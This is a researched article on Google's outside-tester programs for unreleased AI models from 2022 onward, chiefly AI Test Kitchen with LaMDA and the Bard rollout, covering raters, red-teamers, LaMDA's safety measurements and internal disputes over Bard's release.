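# Google's trusted tester programs for unreleased AI models, 2022 to 2026

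## What Google means by a trusted tester

A trusted tester is a person or organisation outside Google that is given access to an unreleased Google product in exchange for feedback. Google has used the term since at least 2010, for software, broadband and phones as well as AI. Since 2022, it has repeatedly let chosen outsiders try AI models and prototypes before the public. The main examples are AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying a conversational model named LaMDA; the chatbot Bard; several Gemini models; prototype agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking actions such as browsing or editing code; and the Gemini 4 models, which went first to vetted cyber defence specialists in 2026.

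Google briefly explained who its testers are in February 2023, just after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that trusted testers would get Bard before the public. *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), an article on the trade news site Search Engine Land, reported the explanation. Google said the testers were a demographically and geographically diverse group of people from outside the company, separate from its Search Quality Raters, who score search results. It said their use of a product helped it understand how real users would probably experience it. Google also said it worked with a third-party supplier to provide the testing, which Search Engine Roundtable, another site about search, reported too. Search Engine Land could not establish how an ordinary reader might join.

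### A practice older than generative AI

In October 2010, Ikai Lan, an engineer on App Engine, Google's service for running web applications, published *Announcing the Matcher API for Trusted Testers*. Lan invited programmers to try a feature that checked incoming data against large numbers of stored queries. They could experiment with it on their own machines and add themselves to a trusted tester list in an online spreadsheet.

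Google's accessibility work offers a fuller example. In 2019 the company was developing Action Blocks, which put picture buttons on a phone's home screen so that a person with a cognitive disability could order a car or call a relative with one tap. *Action Blocks* (Narayanan, 2019) invited carers and family members to join "our trusted tester program" while the product was still in testing. VentureBeat (2019) gave the program's full name as the Accessibility Trusted Tester program. Google's web page *Initiatives and Research* says testers try new products before the general public and send feedback directly to engineering teams, much as the company later said of Bard's testers. Google's *Testing*, a guide for its own product teams, says the testers can provide survey answers, interviews and video recordings of a product in use, among other help. Engineers who do not rely on a screen reader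 cannot easily supply any of this, however good they are at finding bugs.

The label covers many separate programs, which choose testers in very different ways. Google Fiber, the broadband business, tests on small groups of its own customers, typically for one to four months. In Google's *Guidelines for Chrome Enterprise Trusted Testers*, the testers are organisations, and their IT administrators control which features are turned on. A program for prototype Pixel phones had only 15 places, according to HotHardware's *Google Seeks Superfans To Test Next-Gen Pixel Phones, How To Apply*, and applicants had to show deep knowledge of the phones. One Google help page lists two ways to become a tester: a friend or relative who works at Google can nominate you, or you can register at an event. Testers nominated this way would be unlikely to represent the public, but nothing connects that route with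 the Bard testers. Google Labs, which runs experimental products, recruits through a questionnaire. Several of these programs require secrecy.

The word "trusted" does not imply a fixed standard of skill or vetting. Google Cloud (2014) called the term "confusing (and Google-specific)" and renamed its Trusted Tester program the Early Access Program. Other parts of the company kept the old name and were still using it when Google began to show its language models to outsiders.

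### What there is to test in a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described it as "a prediction engine" that builds its response one word at a time from words likely to follow. Always choosing the most probable word produces uncreative answers, so the developers allow some flexibility. The model actually predicts tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Models that accept sound and images turn those into tokens as well. Developers call the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once its context window.

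That flexibility complicates testing. The same question can produce different answers on different days, and many questions have no single right answer for a computer to check against. Google had relied heavily on automated tests. Whittaker (2011), in *How Google Tests Software*, a series of posts from inside the company, argued that people should test by hand only what calls for human judgement, such as the beauty of an interface or a possible breach of privacy. When users found a bug, a tester could write a test that reproduced it and run that test on every version in development. A chatbot's answers largely require human judgement, because somebody has to read them and decide whether they are true, useful and safe. People might also ask far more kinds of questions than any test team could list.

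Hsiao and Collins gave an example in which Bard, asked for easy indoor plants, produced a convincing list but got one plant's scientific name wrong. A reader who knows no botany would have missed the error.

### Employees, raters, red-teamers and the waitlist

Trusted testers are only one of the groups that assess a model before or around its release, and press reports often don't distinguish between them.

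Employees are usually the first to test an unreleased product, a practice software companies call dogfooding. CNBC reported in early 2023 that Google's employees were putting questions to a chatbot named "Apprentice Bard" before the company had announced anything. Staff are numerous, quick to reach and under contract, but they know more about technology than most users do. Fortune (2023) wrote in March that Google had limited Bard to "hand-picked testers", a group that included about 80,000 employees. Pichai's memo to staff, which Fortune quoted, separately mentioned 10,000 trusted testers. Only those 10,000 count under the definition used here, and adding the two figures would greatly overstate how far Bard had spread outside the company. VKTR reported that an earlier Pichai memo also grouped employees with outsiders, referring to "thousands of external and internal testers".

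**Raters** are paid contractors who score answers against written guidelines. Google has more than 10,000 of them for its search engine alone. They must pass a test on the guidelines before they start. In a typical task, they see two versions of a results page, the current one and one under consideration. Raters also worked on Bard. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, found that companies such as Appen and Accenture employed thousands of them, that some earned as little as $14 an hour, and that they could have as little as three minutes to check an answer. Their instructions for judging helpfulness included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". The raters told Alba they did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. Google replied that the suppliers set the working conditions and that raters were only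 one of its methods for improving accuracy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses scores of this kind. People compare or grade a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This trains the model to give answers that people like, which are not always correct, and a grader with three minutes may well prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident. Google told Alba that the Bard ratings did not "directly impact" its models' output, but also that they gave it more precise feedback for improving the models.

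Trusted testers differ from raters, at least in principle, because they use the whole product, often for their own purposes, and can report on things that no guideline mentions. Pay is a less reliable way to tell the two groups apart. Google pays nothing under its trusted tester agreement for Workspace, its office software, while Google Fiber says that some tests may include compensation. A supplier provided the testing for Bard, so its trusted testers and raters may have been more alike than their names suggest.

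**External red-teamers** are outside experts who deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. They might try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, or to extract instructions for attacking a computer network. A tester using the model to plan a holiday is unlikely to find either problem, so an absence of complaints from ordinary testers is weak evidence about severe risks. Equally, a red-teamer testing for dangerous chemistry learns little about whether the product is pleasant to use or gives correct train times. Developers can publish red-teaming results in a model card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, but there is no comparable place to publish feedback from trusted testers.

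**Waitlisted users** are members of the public who sign up and are admitted gradually, whereas Google picks its trusted testers. Google opened a waitlist for Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March 2023. The distinction is not always clear. Just before the waitlist opened, Google invited some of its "Pixel Superfans", enthusiasts for its phones, to use Bard early, according to 9to5Google's *Google is giving some Pixel Superfans early access to Bard*. Google picked them, as it does trusted testers, but for their loyalty to its products rather than for a range of backgrounds.

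### The stages of release

These groups form a sequence in which access widens and Google's control weakens. Google followed a version of it in 2009 for Wave, a collaboration tool. According to eWeek's *Google Offers Caveats, Teaser For Google Wave Preview*, Google tested Wave with thousands of employees and thousands of outside developers before inviting 100,000 more users. The full sequence for an AI model has five stages.

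| Stage | What Google can learn | What Google can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Whether the product works in daily use; its most obvious faults | Nearly everything, including whether outsiders know that the product exists |
| Trusted testers | How people without inside knowledge use it and what they misunderstand | Who takes part, how many, and what they may disclose |
| Waitlist or private preview | Rarer faults; the variety of real requests; the load on its computers | The pace of admission, the countries, the features |
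| Paying subscribers | Whether people value it enough to pay; the effects of heavy use | Numbers, through the price; use per person, through quotas |
| General availability | Behaviour at full scale, including misuse | Mostly use, through filters and rules; hardly who takes part |

Google Cloud uses different terms for its business customers. It defines early access as a closed, invitation-only test of a product that may never reach the market, and calls such tests rare. A "preview" is a product that customers can test before general availability, the stage at which it is open to all customers and ready for real work. A preview lasts about six months on average, comes with no contractual promise of reliability, and is meant for test environments unless Google states otherwise. Google often announces previews publicly, so the term alone is little guide to how many people have access. Google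 also runs a members-only preview for Workspace developers, who are not allowed to share the unreleased features with their own customers.

Products can skip stages. Google Cloud says a product may not go through Preview, and in 2014 it expected most products to skip early access. Bard went from its waitlist to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 without a stage for paying subscribers. Testing also continues after release. When Google changes its search engine, it usually begins by turning the new feature on for about 0.1% of users. It then compares their behaviour with that of a control group, rather than asking for their opinions.

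Keeping a product with a small group also conflicts with an older habit at Google. Whittaker said the company usually aimed to build the core of a product and release it to as many people as feasible as soon as it was useful. Gmail was open to users under a "beta" tag for four years. A decision to hold an AI model back therefore needs explaining, and safety is only one possible reason. Others are computing power and competition. Pichai wrote that Bard would start with a smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts* argued that Google had no product to share when it announced Bard a day before a Microsoft event, and that Bard was "vaporware, supposedly being released to 'trusted testers.'" If so, the tester stage let Google claim a place in the market while it finished the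 work. All three reasons could apply to the same release, and a company has an obvious interest in stressing the most responsible one.

### Six questions for every case

The cases from AI Test Kitchen to Gemini 4 differ in almost every detail, but the same six questions apply to each:

- Who got access, and did Google choose them for their background, their expertise or their business?
- How many were they?
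- How long did they have the model before a wider group did?
- Under what limits did they use it, for instance on countries, features or the length of a conversation?
- What reason did Google state for holding the model back?
- What was the result, both in what Google changed and in what other people found after release?

The result of the testing is the hardest part to establish. Chrome Enterprise and the Workspace agreement both treat all trusted tester feedback as confidential. Where such terms apply, outsiders can compare a product before and after the tester stage, or look for faults that remained, but they can seldom tell whether a tester's complaint led to a particular change.

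## AI Test Kitchen: the LaMDA app of 2022

AI Test Kitchen was a phone app in which people outside Google could try LaMDA, the company's Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google introduced the model in 2021 and said it could converse on any topic. In 2022 the app offered three short demonstrations, and only the one about dogs allowed free conversation.

### From employees to small groups of outsiders

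Google's staff tested LaMDA first. At its developer conference on 11 May 2022, Pichai (2022) said that thousands of employees had tried the model, and that this had improved its quality and reduced inaccurate or offensive responses. He then announced an improved model, LaMDA 2, and the app that would take it to a broader audience. The same day, Ghahramani (2022) wrote in *Understanding the world through language* that Google would open the app "to small groups of people gradually".

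It is not entirely clear which outsiders first got access. Quartz reported that Google would invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to use the app. Pichai said Google would assess the feedback with AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, but that does not necessarily mean they would get the app. Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills* (2022) described the app that month as a closed beta. The people invited would count as trusted testers under the definition used here, although Google's announcements did not call them that.

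The invitation stage lasted about 15 weeks. Google opened public sign-up for a waitlist on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google's *Join us in the AI Test Kitchen* (2022) promised a gradual release to "small groups of users in the US", and Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that Android users would get access first, with iPhone users to follow within weeks. In October, Google extended the sign-up to the United Kingdom, according to Tech Newsday's *Google launches Lamda in the U.K* (2022), and to Australia and New Zealand.

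In its May, August and October announcements, Google did not say how many outsiders were testing the app, how long people might wait for access, or how many of those who signed up it expected to admit. The only figure it gave was "thousands", which referred to employees.

### Why Google was cautious

Pichai warned in the keynote that the model "might still generate inaccurate, inappropriate, or offensive responses". According to the August announcement, product experts whom Google had asked to attack the model found that it sometimes failed to respond to identity terms because it had difficulty telling harmless uses from hostile ones. It also produced answers that stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content and for personal information, and said that these had minimised the risk but not eliminated it.

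In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had already measured faults of this kind in an earlier version of the model. They trained its largest form, with 137 billion parameters (the values a model learns), on 1.56 trillion words of public conversation and web text. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a much smaller set of examples that people had written or labelled.

To measure safety, the team wrote rules that barred LaMDA from giving harmful advice, demeaning groups of people, spreading dangerous misinformation or taking sides on a candidate or party. Raters held 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some meant to make it break a rule. Other raters checked each response against the rules. A response counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three raters saw no violation. The final test used 1,458 turns from hostile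 conversations that the team had kept out of the training data.

Groundedness is the percentage of responses that an authoritative source can support, counting only responses that make claims about the outside world. The team tested it on 784 turns of conversation. A grounded answer can still be wrong if its source is wrong, but a reader can check it.

| Largest model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
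|---|---|---|
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |
| Sensible in context | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific to the context | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |

Most of the safety gain came from training LaMDA to rate its own responses. The model generated several candidate responses and predicted how raters would score each one. The system discarded any candidate whose predicted safety score fell below a threshold and sent the user the best remaining one.

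To improve groundedness, the team also taught LaMDA to look things up. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA first drafted a reply claiming that she had inspired the painter Miró, which is implausible because her first solo exhibitions came after his career. The model sent two queries to a search tool, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a remark about Gascoigne's Japanese flower arranging and a link to a gallery's website.

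Despite these large improvements, about one in 21 responses in hostile testing was still unsafe, and more than a quarter of the responses with factual claims had no support. Model size affected groundedness more than safety. A fine-tuned version with 2 billion parameters scored 93.8% on safety, well above the largest model without fine-tuning, but 53% on groundedness. Bard later launched with a smaller version of LaMDA, so a loss of factual reliability was foreseeable.

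The paper also gives a good reason to bring in outsiders. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most of the people who attacked the model found common problems but missed rare ones, and they wanted continuous testing by a larger and more diverse group. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the raters, and the researchers had written their rules for American society. AI Test Kitchen could reach a wider range of people, but the problems they could find depended on what the app let them type.

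### What the three demos allowed

In Imagine It, the user named a real or imaginary place and LaMDA described it. The user then picked one of a few automatically generated questions for the model to answer (9to5Google, 2022). Pichai gave the Mariana Trench as an example and said that a planet made of ice cream would work too. Users had a very wide choice of subject, but they could not ask their own follow-up questions, dispute an answer or ask for a source, which are the obvious ways to expose a false statement.

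List It split a goal, such as planting a vegetable garden, into smaller tasks, which the user could split again. Here too the user typed only once, so they could not argue about the result. A Gizmodo Australia reporter who tried the app in its first weeks in Australia asked how to fly to the Moon, how to delete a Twitter account and whether Donald Trump paid taxes, so the app evidently let people enter political questions.

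Only Talk About It let users write every message. LaMDA played a tennis ball that was fond of dogs, and it tried to steer every conversation back to dogs. Gizmodo Australia's reporter tried several times to talk about cats and gave up. The first session ended after five or six prompts, which left little time for the gradual persuasion that often gets a chatbot to break its rules. In a second session, the reporter got LaMDA to agree that the tennis ball was a dog.

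The dog demo had a research purpose. Pichai described staying on topic as a hard problem for language models that mattered for uses such as teaching, where a pupil should be able to follow their curiosity without leaving the subject. Giving LaMDA a subject and letting strangers try to change it was a sensible way to test whether it could stay on topic. The other two demos are harder to defend as experiments, because their menus and single inputs mostly hid mistakes.

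Testers could label each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* (2022) reported that Google planned to use the feedback in future versions and did not link it to testers' Google accounts. "Offensive" and "untrue" roughly match the paper's measures of safety and groundedness, but the labels were much weaker evidence. Each came from one user, probably judging from memory, while three raters voted on each answer in the paper and could look for a source. The app's talking tennis ball also made few claims that users would think to check. Keeping the labels separate from accounts protected privacy, but it would have made it harder to see whether people of different ages or countries objected to different answers.

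Chung (2022) announced the Australian release in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, eight weeks after the American sign-up opened. The post repeats the August account of LaMDA's faults almost word for word and credits employees and expert attackers with finding them. Pichai had promised to share findings "as we go", but the post reports nothing that users of the app had discovered.

### The claim that LaMDA was sentient

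In June 2022, after Google announced the app but before it opened public sign-up, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and awareness. Google rejected the claim. It had fired Lemoine by the time sign-up opened (Android Police, 2022).

Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient shaped how the press covered the launch. Engadget's headline called LaMDA a "supposedly-sentient chatbot", and the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022) presented the sign-up mainly as a chance to try the chatbot Lemoine had described. Google's announcement did not mention him. Some testers wanted to find out whether LaMDA was sentient, which the app could not tell them. Gizmodo Australia's reporter tried to make the tennis ball character question its own reality and concluded that LaMDA was probably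 not sentient, but added that the demos made it difficult to tell.

An unrestricted conversation would not have settled the matter either. Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA a single opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, and raters found that 91% of its later messages fit the role. As the mountain, it told one user that it was extremely excited when people visited. A system that will describe a mountain's excitement after one line of prompting can describe its own feelings just as fluently, so what it says about itself is very weak evidence of whether it has any. LaMDA's design was also not unusual. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether language models can be conscious, pointed out that LaMDA used the same basic architecture as earlier models such as GPT-3.

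Google's LaMDA paper, published five months before Lemoine's claim became news, warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems and that others could exploit this to deceive them. It also cited earlier research showing that people extend social expectations to humanlike machines even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Google had shown all three of the app's demos in May, before Lemoine went public, so the app's narrow design was not a response to the publicity.

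### Images, music and Google Labs

*3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide* (Dean, 2022) announced Season 2, the app's next set of demos, on 2 November. The new demos moved the app from conversation to pictures. City Dreamer would let people build themed cities, and Wobble would let them design a friendly monster that could dance. In Wobble, users chose a material, such as clay, felt, marzipan or rubber, and then dressed the creature (The Verge, 2022). The Verge found the demos "extremely constrained" compared with other image generators, which let people ask for whatever they liked. Josh Woodward, a senior director of product management at Google, told the site that one purpose of the app was to get feedback from the public.

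Dean's post also mentions a different kind of outside test, in which writers working with Google used Wordcraft, a writing tool built on LaMDA. Google had published a first volume of their stories. Because the writers used the model for their own work, they could notice faults that a visitor to a five-minute demo would miss.

In May 2023 Google added MusicLM, a model that turns a written description into music, to the app. Peters (2023) reported in *Google now lets you sign up for its Search and Workspace AI* that a new Google Labs page was also taking sign-ups for AI features in Search and in Google's office software, and for an "AI-first notebook" called Project Tailwind. Google Labs gradually took over the app's role. The Google Labs website, *The home for AI experiments at Google*, now offers various tools, including ones for making films and trying on clothes.

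### Whether the limits were justified

In May 2022, before the public had access, Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI systems, told The Verge that Google's complete control over what it shared would give outsiders only "a skewed understanding of how the system works". Quartz repeated the remark and added that restricting feedback could also harm the product.

In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its own chatbot, BlenderBot 3, with fewer restrictions than AI Test Kitchen. People soon got it to say creepy and untrue things and to criticise Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The Verge's *Google has opened up the waitlist to talk to its experimental AI* argued that provoking such responses was largely the point of a public release. Mary Williamson, a research engineering manager at Meta, told the site that many companies avoided testing chatbots in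 public because the chatbots' remarks could damage the company. Many researchers nevertheless thought the public would try things no engineer would think of.

Google had reasons to fear such damage. In 2015 its photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and in 2016 Twitter users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce neo-Nazi messages soon after its release. Tay is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it learned from the people who talked to it, and users of Google's app could not teach LaMDA this way. The measured error rates are a better argument, because a model that gives unsupported answers more than a quarter of the time when it states facts could mislead many people if Google offered it to everyone who uses its search engine.

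That argument supports keeping the number of testers small, but it is a much weaker reason for giving them so little to do. Google could have let several hundred outside researchers question LaMDA freely, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and the possible harm would have been slight. These researchers might have found the rare faults that Thoppilan and colleagues said their own testers were missing. Raji's criticism seems right on this point.

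The other criticism is that Google's caution let a competitor get ahead. On 30 November 2022, four weeks after Google announced Season 2, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with an account type whatever they wanted. According to Platformer's *How Google is making up for lost time*, the press widely reported that Pichai had declared a "code red" in response, but he later denied it.

The app probably had little to do with Google's delay in releasing a general chatbot. Google had a working conversational model in 2021, and thousands of its employees had used it by May 2022, so it could have prepared a chatbot whether or not a few outsiders were testing the app. It chose not to because of safety concerns and possibly also the computing power required. Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it also made false statements, which showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot with such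 faults. Google could hardly have learned this from demos designed to hide them.

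## Bard: six weeks with testers before the public waitlist

Bard was Google's chatbot response to ChatGPT. Google gave trusted testers access on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had Bard for 43 days before Google opened a public waitlist in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March. Google ended the waitlist 50 days later, on 10 May.

Google committed to a wider release before these testers could report anything. In the post announcing the test, Pichai said the public would get Bard "in the coming weeks". He also said Google would combine outside feedback with its own testing to make sure that Bard's responses met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". The LaMDA researchers had quantified all three a year earlier, but Pichai gave no figures, so nobody outside Google could later check whether Bard met the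 bar.

### Why the testers got a small model

Bard ran on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so let Google gather feedback from more people. A model of this kind uses nearly all of its parameters to produce each token, so one a tenth as large needs about a tenth of the computation per answer and can serve roughly ten times as many people on the same computers.

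The number of testers matters because serious faults can be rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 produces dangerous advice. If 500 testers hold one conversation each, the chance that at least one of them encounters the fault is about 5%. With 10,000 testers, it is about 63%. But the testers also have to recognise the fault and report it. If only one in ten would do so, the chance that Google hears about it from 10,000 testers falls to just under 10%.

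The disadvantage was lower accuracy, since a small LaMDA had scored much worse on groundedness than the largest one. Pichai did not say how large Bard's version was. Testers would probably find more factual errors in a small model, including some that a larger model would not have made. Reports of those errors would be little help with the larger models Google meant to use later. According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, employees began testing a larger version, "Big Bard", in mid-March, around when the public got the small one.

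### The telescope error

Bard's first famous mistake appeared in a Google advertisement, a short animation posted on Twitter. In it, a user asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Pichai's announcement had used much the same question as an example. One of Bard's answers suggested that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Coulter and Bensinger reported on 8 February, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004.

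Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day, erasing $100 billion in market value. The error was probably not the only cause. Google also disappointed investors at an event that day by giving no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had presented a version of its search engine, Bing, with ChatGPT's functions the day before.

A Google spokesperson told Coulter and Bensinger that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. The error was a strange argument for the programme, because Google had chosen this one answer to advertise Bard and any employee with a search engine could have checked it in a few minutes. Thousands of outsiders can help find faults that nobody has thought to look for, but this mistake suggests that Google was in a hurry rather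 than short of testers.

Employees brought the error up at a company meeting on 2 March. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that one of them called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. He also said Bard was "not search" but a collaborative service that could spark people's imagination, though he conceded that Google could not stop people from using it like search.

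Pichai had mentioned creativity in February too, but his main examples were requests for facts, such as the telescope's discoveries and the best strikers in football. People who want ideas for a story can tolerate more errors than people who want to look something up, so Google lowered the standard Bard had to meet by presenting it as a creative companion.

### Eighty thousand employees and ten thousand testers

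A week after the telescope error, Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours trying to "pressure test Bard", according to VKTR's account of a memo that leaked on 15 February. TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* reported two to four hours a day, but other accounts of the memo do not. *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot* (Rowe, 2023) reported that employees were already working on Bard that week. The trusted testers had started about a week before most of the staff, although staff usually start first.

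Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Search, sent employees more specific instructions, which Goodwin summarised in *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. Employees could rewrite a bad answer, and the new version had to be polite, casual, neutral and in the first person. They were not to make assumptions about people based on traits such as race, age or religion, or to describe Bard as a person with emotions. If an answer was hateful or abusive, or gave legal, medical or financial advice, they were to give it a thumbs-down and not rewrite it. Raghavan wanted staff to rewrite answers only on topics they understood well, and offered them a badge for their internal profiles as an incentive, according to 9to5Google.

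A rewritten answer can serve as training data almost immediately. Developers pair it with the original question, collect many such pairs, and fine-tune the model to give a higher probability to each word of the better answers. From a thumbs-down, they learn only that an answer was bad, so someone else has to write a good one. Google's overview of Bard, by James Manyika, the company's head of technology and society, said that trained evaluators wrote better responses to replace flagged ones, and that these became fine-tuning data. A Google director who worked on Bard later told Search Engine Journal that thumbs-down reports from users were one way Bard would learn.

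This kind of training probably changes a chatbot's manner more easily than its accuracy. Thousands of polite rewrites can make a model more polite on every subject, but correcting the date of the first exoplanet picture does little to improve its answers to other astronomy questions. Raghavan's instructions also kept employees from rewriting medical and legal answers, where mistakes can do great harm. That was sensible, because few software engineers are qualified to correct those answers, but it left the work to other people.

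Pichai gave the final numbers in a second memo on 21 March, which CNBC obtained and Newsio reproduces in full. He thanked the 80,000 employees who had helped test Bard and said Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers "from a variety of backgrounds and perspectives". If each employee spent two to four hours on it, they contributed 160,000 to 320,000 hours in total.

No similar estimate is possible for the outside testers. Pichai counted invitations, so fewer than 10,000 people may have used Bard, and he did not say when they joined or how much they used it. Google wanted them for their variety of backgrounds, but employees outnumbered them eight to one, and the much larger volume of staff feedback could easily have obscured theirs unless Google analysed the two separately.

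### Objections inside Google

Some of the employees who tried Bard did not want Google to release it. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death. In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

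Jen Gennai led Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the company's AI principles. In December 2022 she told the team that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Child safety would still require 100%, she said, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. If Google applied that advice to Bard, a tester's report of bias in February would have counted for less than a few months earlier.

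In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk assessment of Bard. They recommended blocking the release because they believed the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she overruled the assessment.

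Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether Google should proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

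The two sides disagree about whether Gennai softened the assessment, and outsiders would need both versions of the document to settle that. But in her replies she does not deny that the reviewers advised against the release. The press reports may make the staff look more united than they were, since unhappy employees have more reason to talk to journalists. Bloomberg also found people at Google who thought that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

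### Could testers have delayed the release?

Google has not published what the trusted testers said about Bard, so their influence can only be judged indirectly. The best evidence is how Google responded to the risk assessment. Google employees whose job was to review AI products put their recommendation in writing shortly before the release, and the company went ahead despite it. An outside tester who gave an answer a thumbs-down had far less standing in the company than these reviewers did.

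After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives who reviewed Google's advanced technology and told them that Pichai was pushing hard for the company to release its AI. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai later told her staff that Walker's message was "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said that they would maintain safety standards. Even so, complaints from testers seem unlikely to have persuaded this group to wait unless they revealed something much worse than the errors it already knew about.

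Some evidence suggests that Google could have held Bard back. It announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 and judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the Times, although Google had no competitor like ChatGPT at the time. Pichai's promise of a release "in the coming weeks" was also vague enough that Google could have postponed Bard by a week or two without anyone outside noticing.

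Objections seem to have affected how Google released Bard. The company told the Times that it had chosen a limited experiment because of the internal debates. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) explains that a gradual launch let the Bard team learn from trusted testers' use of the product and "make adjustments as needed". It also says that Google releases generative AI to the public only after the product has incorporated the mitigations its reviewers recommend or require. Testers could probably improve Bard, and a reviewer's concern could lead to a new filter. But neither process has an obvious place for advice to delay the release, and there is no sign that testers could have stopped it.

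Google later restructured the Responsible Innovation team, after Gennai had left her post, according to OODA Loop.

### From the waitlist to open access

In his memo on the day the waitlist opened, Pichai warned employees that "Things will go wrong" as more people used Bard, but said that users' feedback was critical to improving it. Hsiao and Collins similarly told the public that Google had learned a lot from testing Bard and now needed feedback from more people. They did not describe anything the trusted testers had found.

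Google capped the number of exchanges new users could have in a conversation with Bard, to keep conversations helpful and on topic. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button suggested searches to help users check the answer.

On the first day, Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher in Hong Kong, asked Bard which side it would take in the US Justice Department's antitrust lawsuit against Google. Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Bard sided with the government and hoped the court would make Google start dismantling its monopoly. Google's response, which a spokesperson gave to Prakash, was that Bard should not favour one viewpoint on subjective topics. Raghavan had asked employees for neutral answers about five weeks earlier, so Google knew what it wanted but could not get Bard to do it reliably.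 Many of Google's 80,000 employees might also have thought to ask about the lawsuit.

A single embarrassing answer doesn't show how often Bard failed. Liedtke (2023) used it for several hours in the first week for the Associated Press article *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* and got both very good answers and errors. Investors did not seem worried, as Alphabet's shares were up almost 4% at midday on the day the waitlist opened.

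Hsiao (2023), in *What’s ahead for Bard*, announced the end of the waitlist on 10 May and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. European Union countries were not among them, according to *Google Bard’s Global Vision for Generative AI at Google I/O* (2023). Google had also recently replaced LaMDA in Bard with PaLM 2, which was better at mathematics, reasoning and writing code. This made some earlier feedback less useful, because the new model would make different mistakes. Rewritten answers remained more useful, since developers can fine-tune a new model on the same question-and-answer pairs.

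Hsiao linked several new features, including more precise citations for code, a dark theme and a way to export code to another company's programming tool, to feedback from software developers. These are the clearest examples of feedback on Bard leading to particular changes, but Hsiao did not link them to the trusted testers, and most of them made Bard more convenient, not more truthful or safer.

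In July, Google invited thousands of frequent Bard users to a private forum on the chat service Discord, Alba (2023) reported in *Google insiders are slamming Bard for not being worth it*. By October the forum had almost 9,000 members, nearly as many as Google had invited to be trusted testers. Because Google had chosen heavy users, the forum was unlikely to include people who had tried Bard and given up. Moderators told members to avoid politics and religion, and banned one who raised concerns about a contract to supply Israel's military with AI tools.

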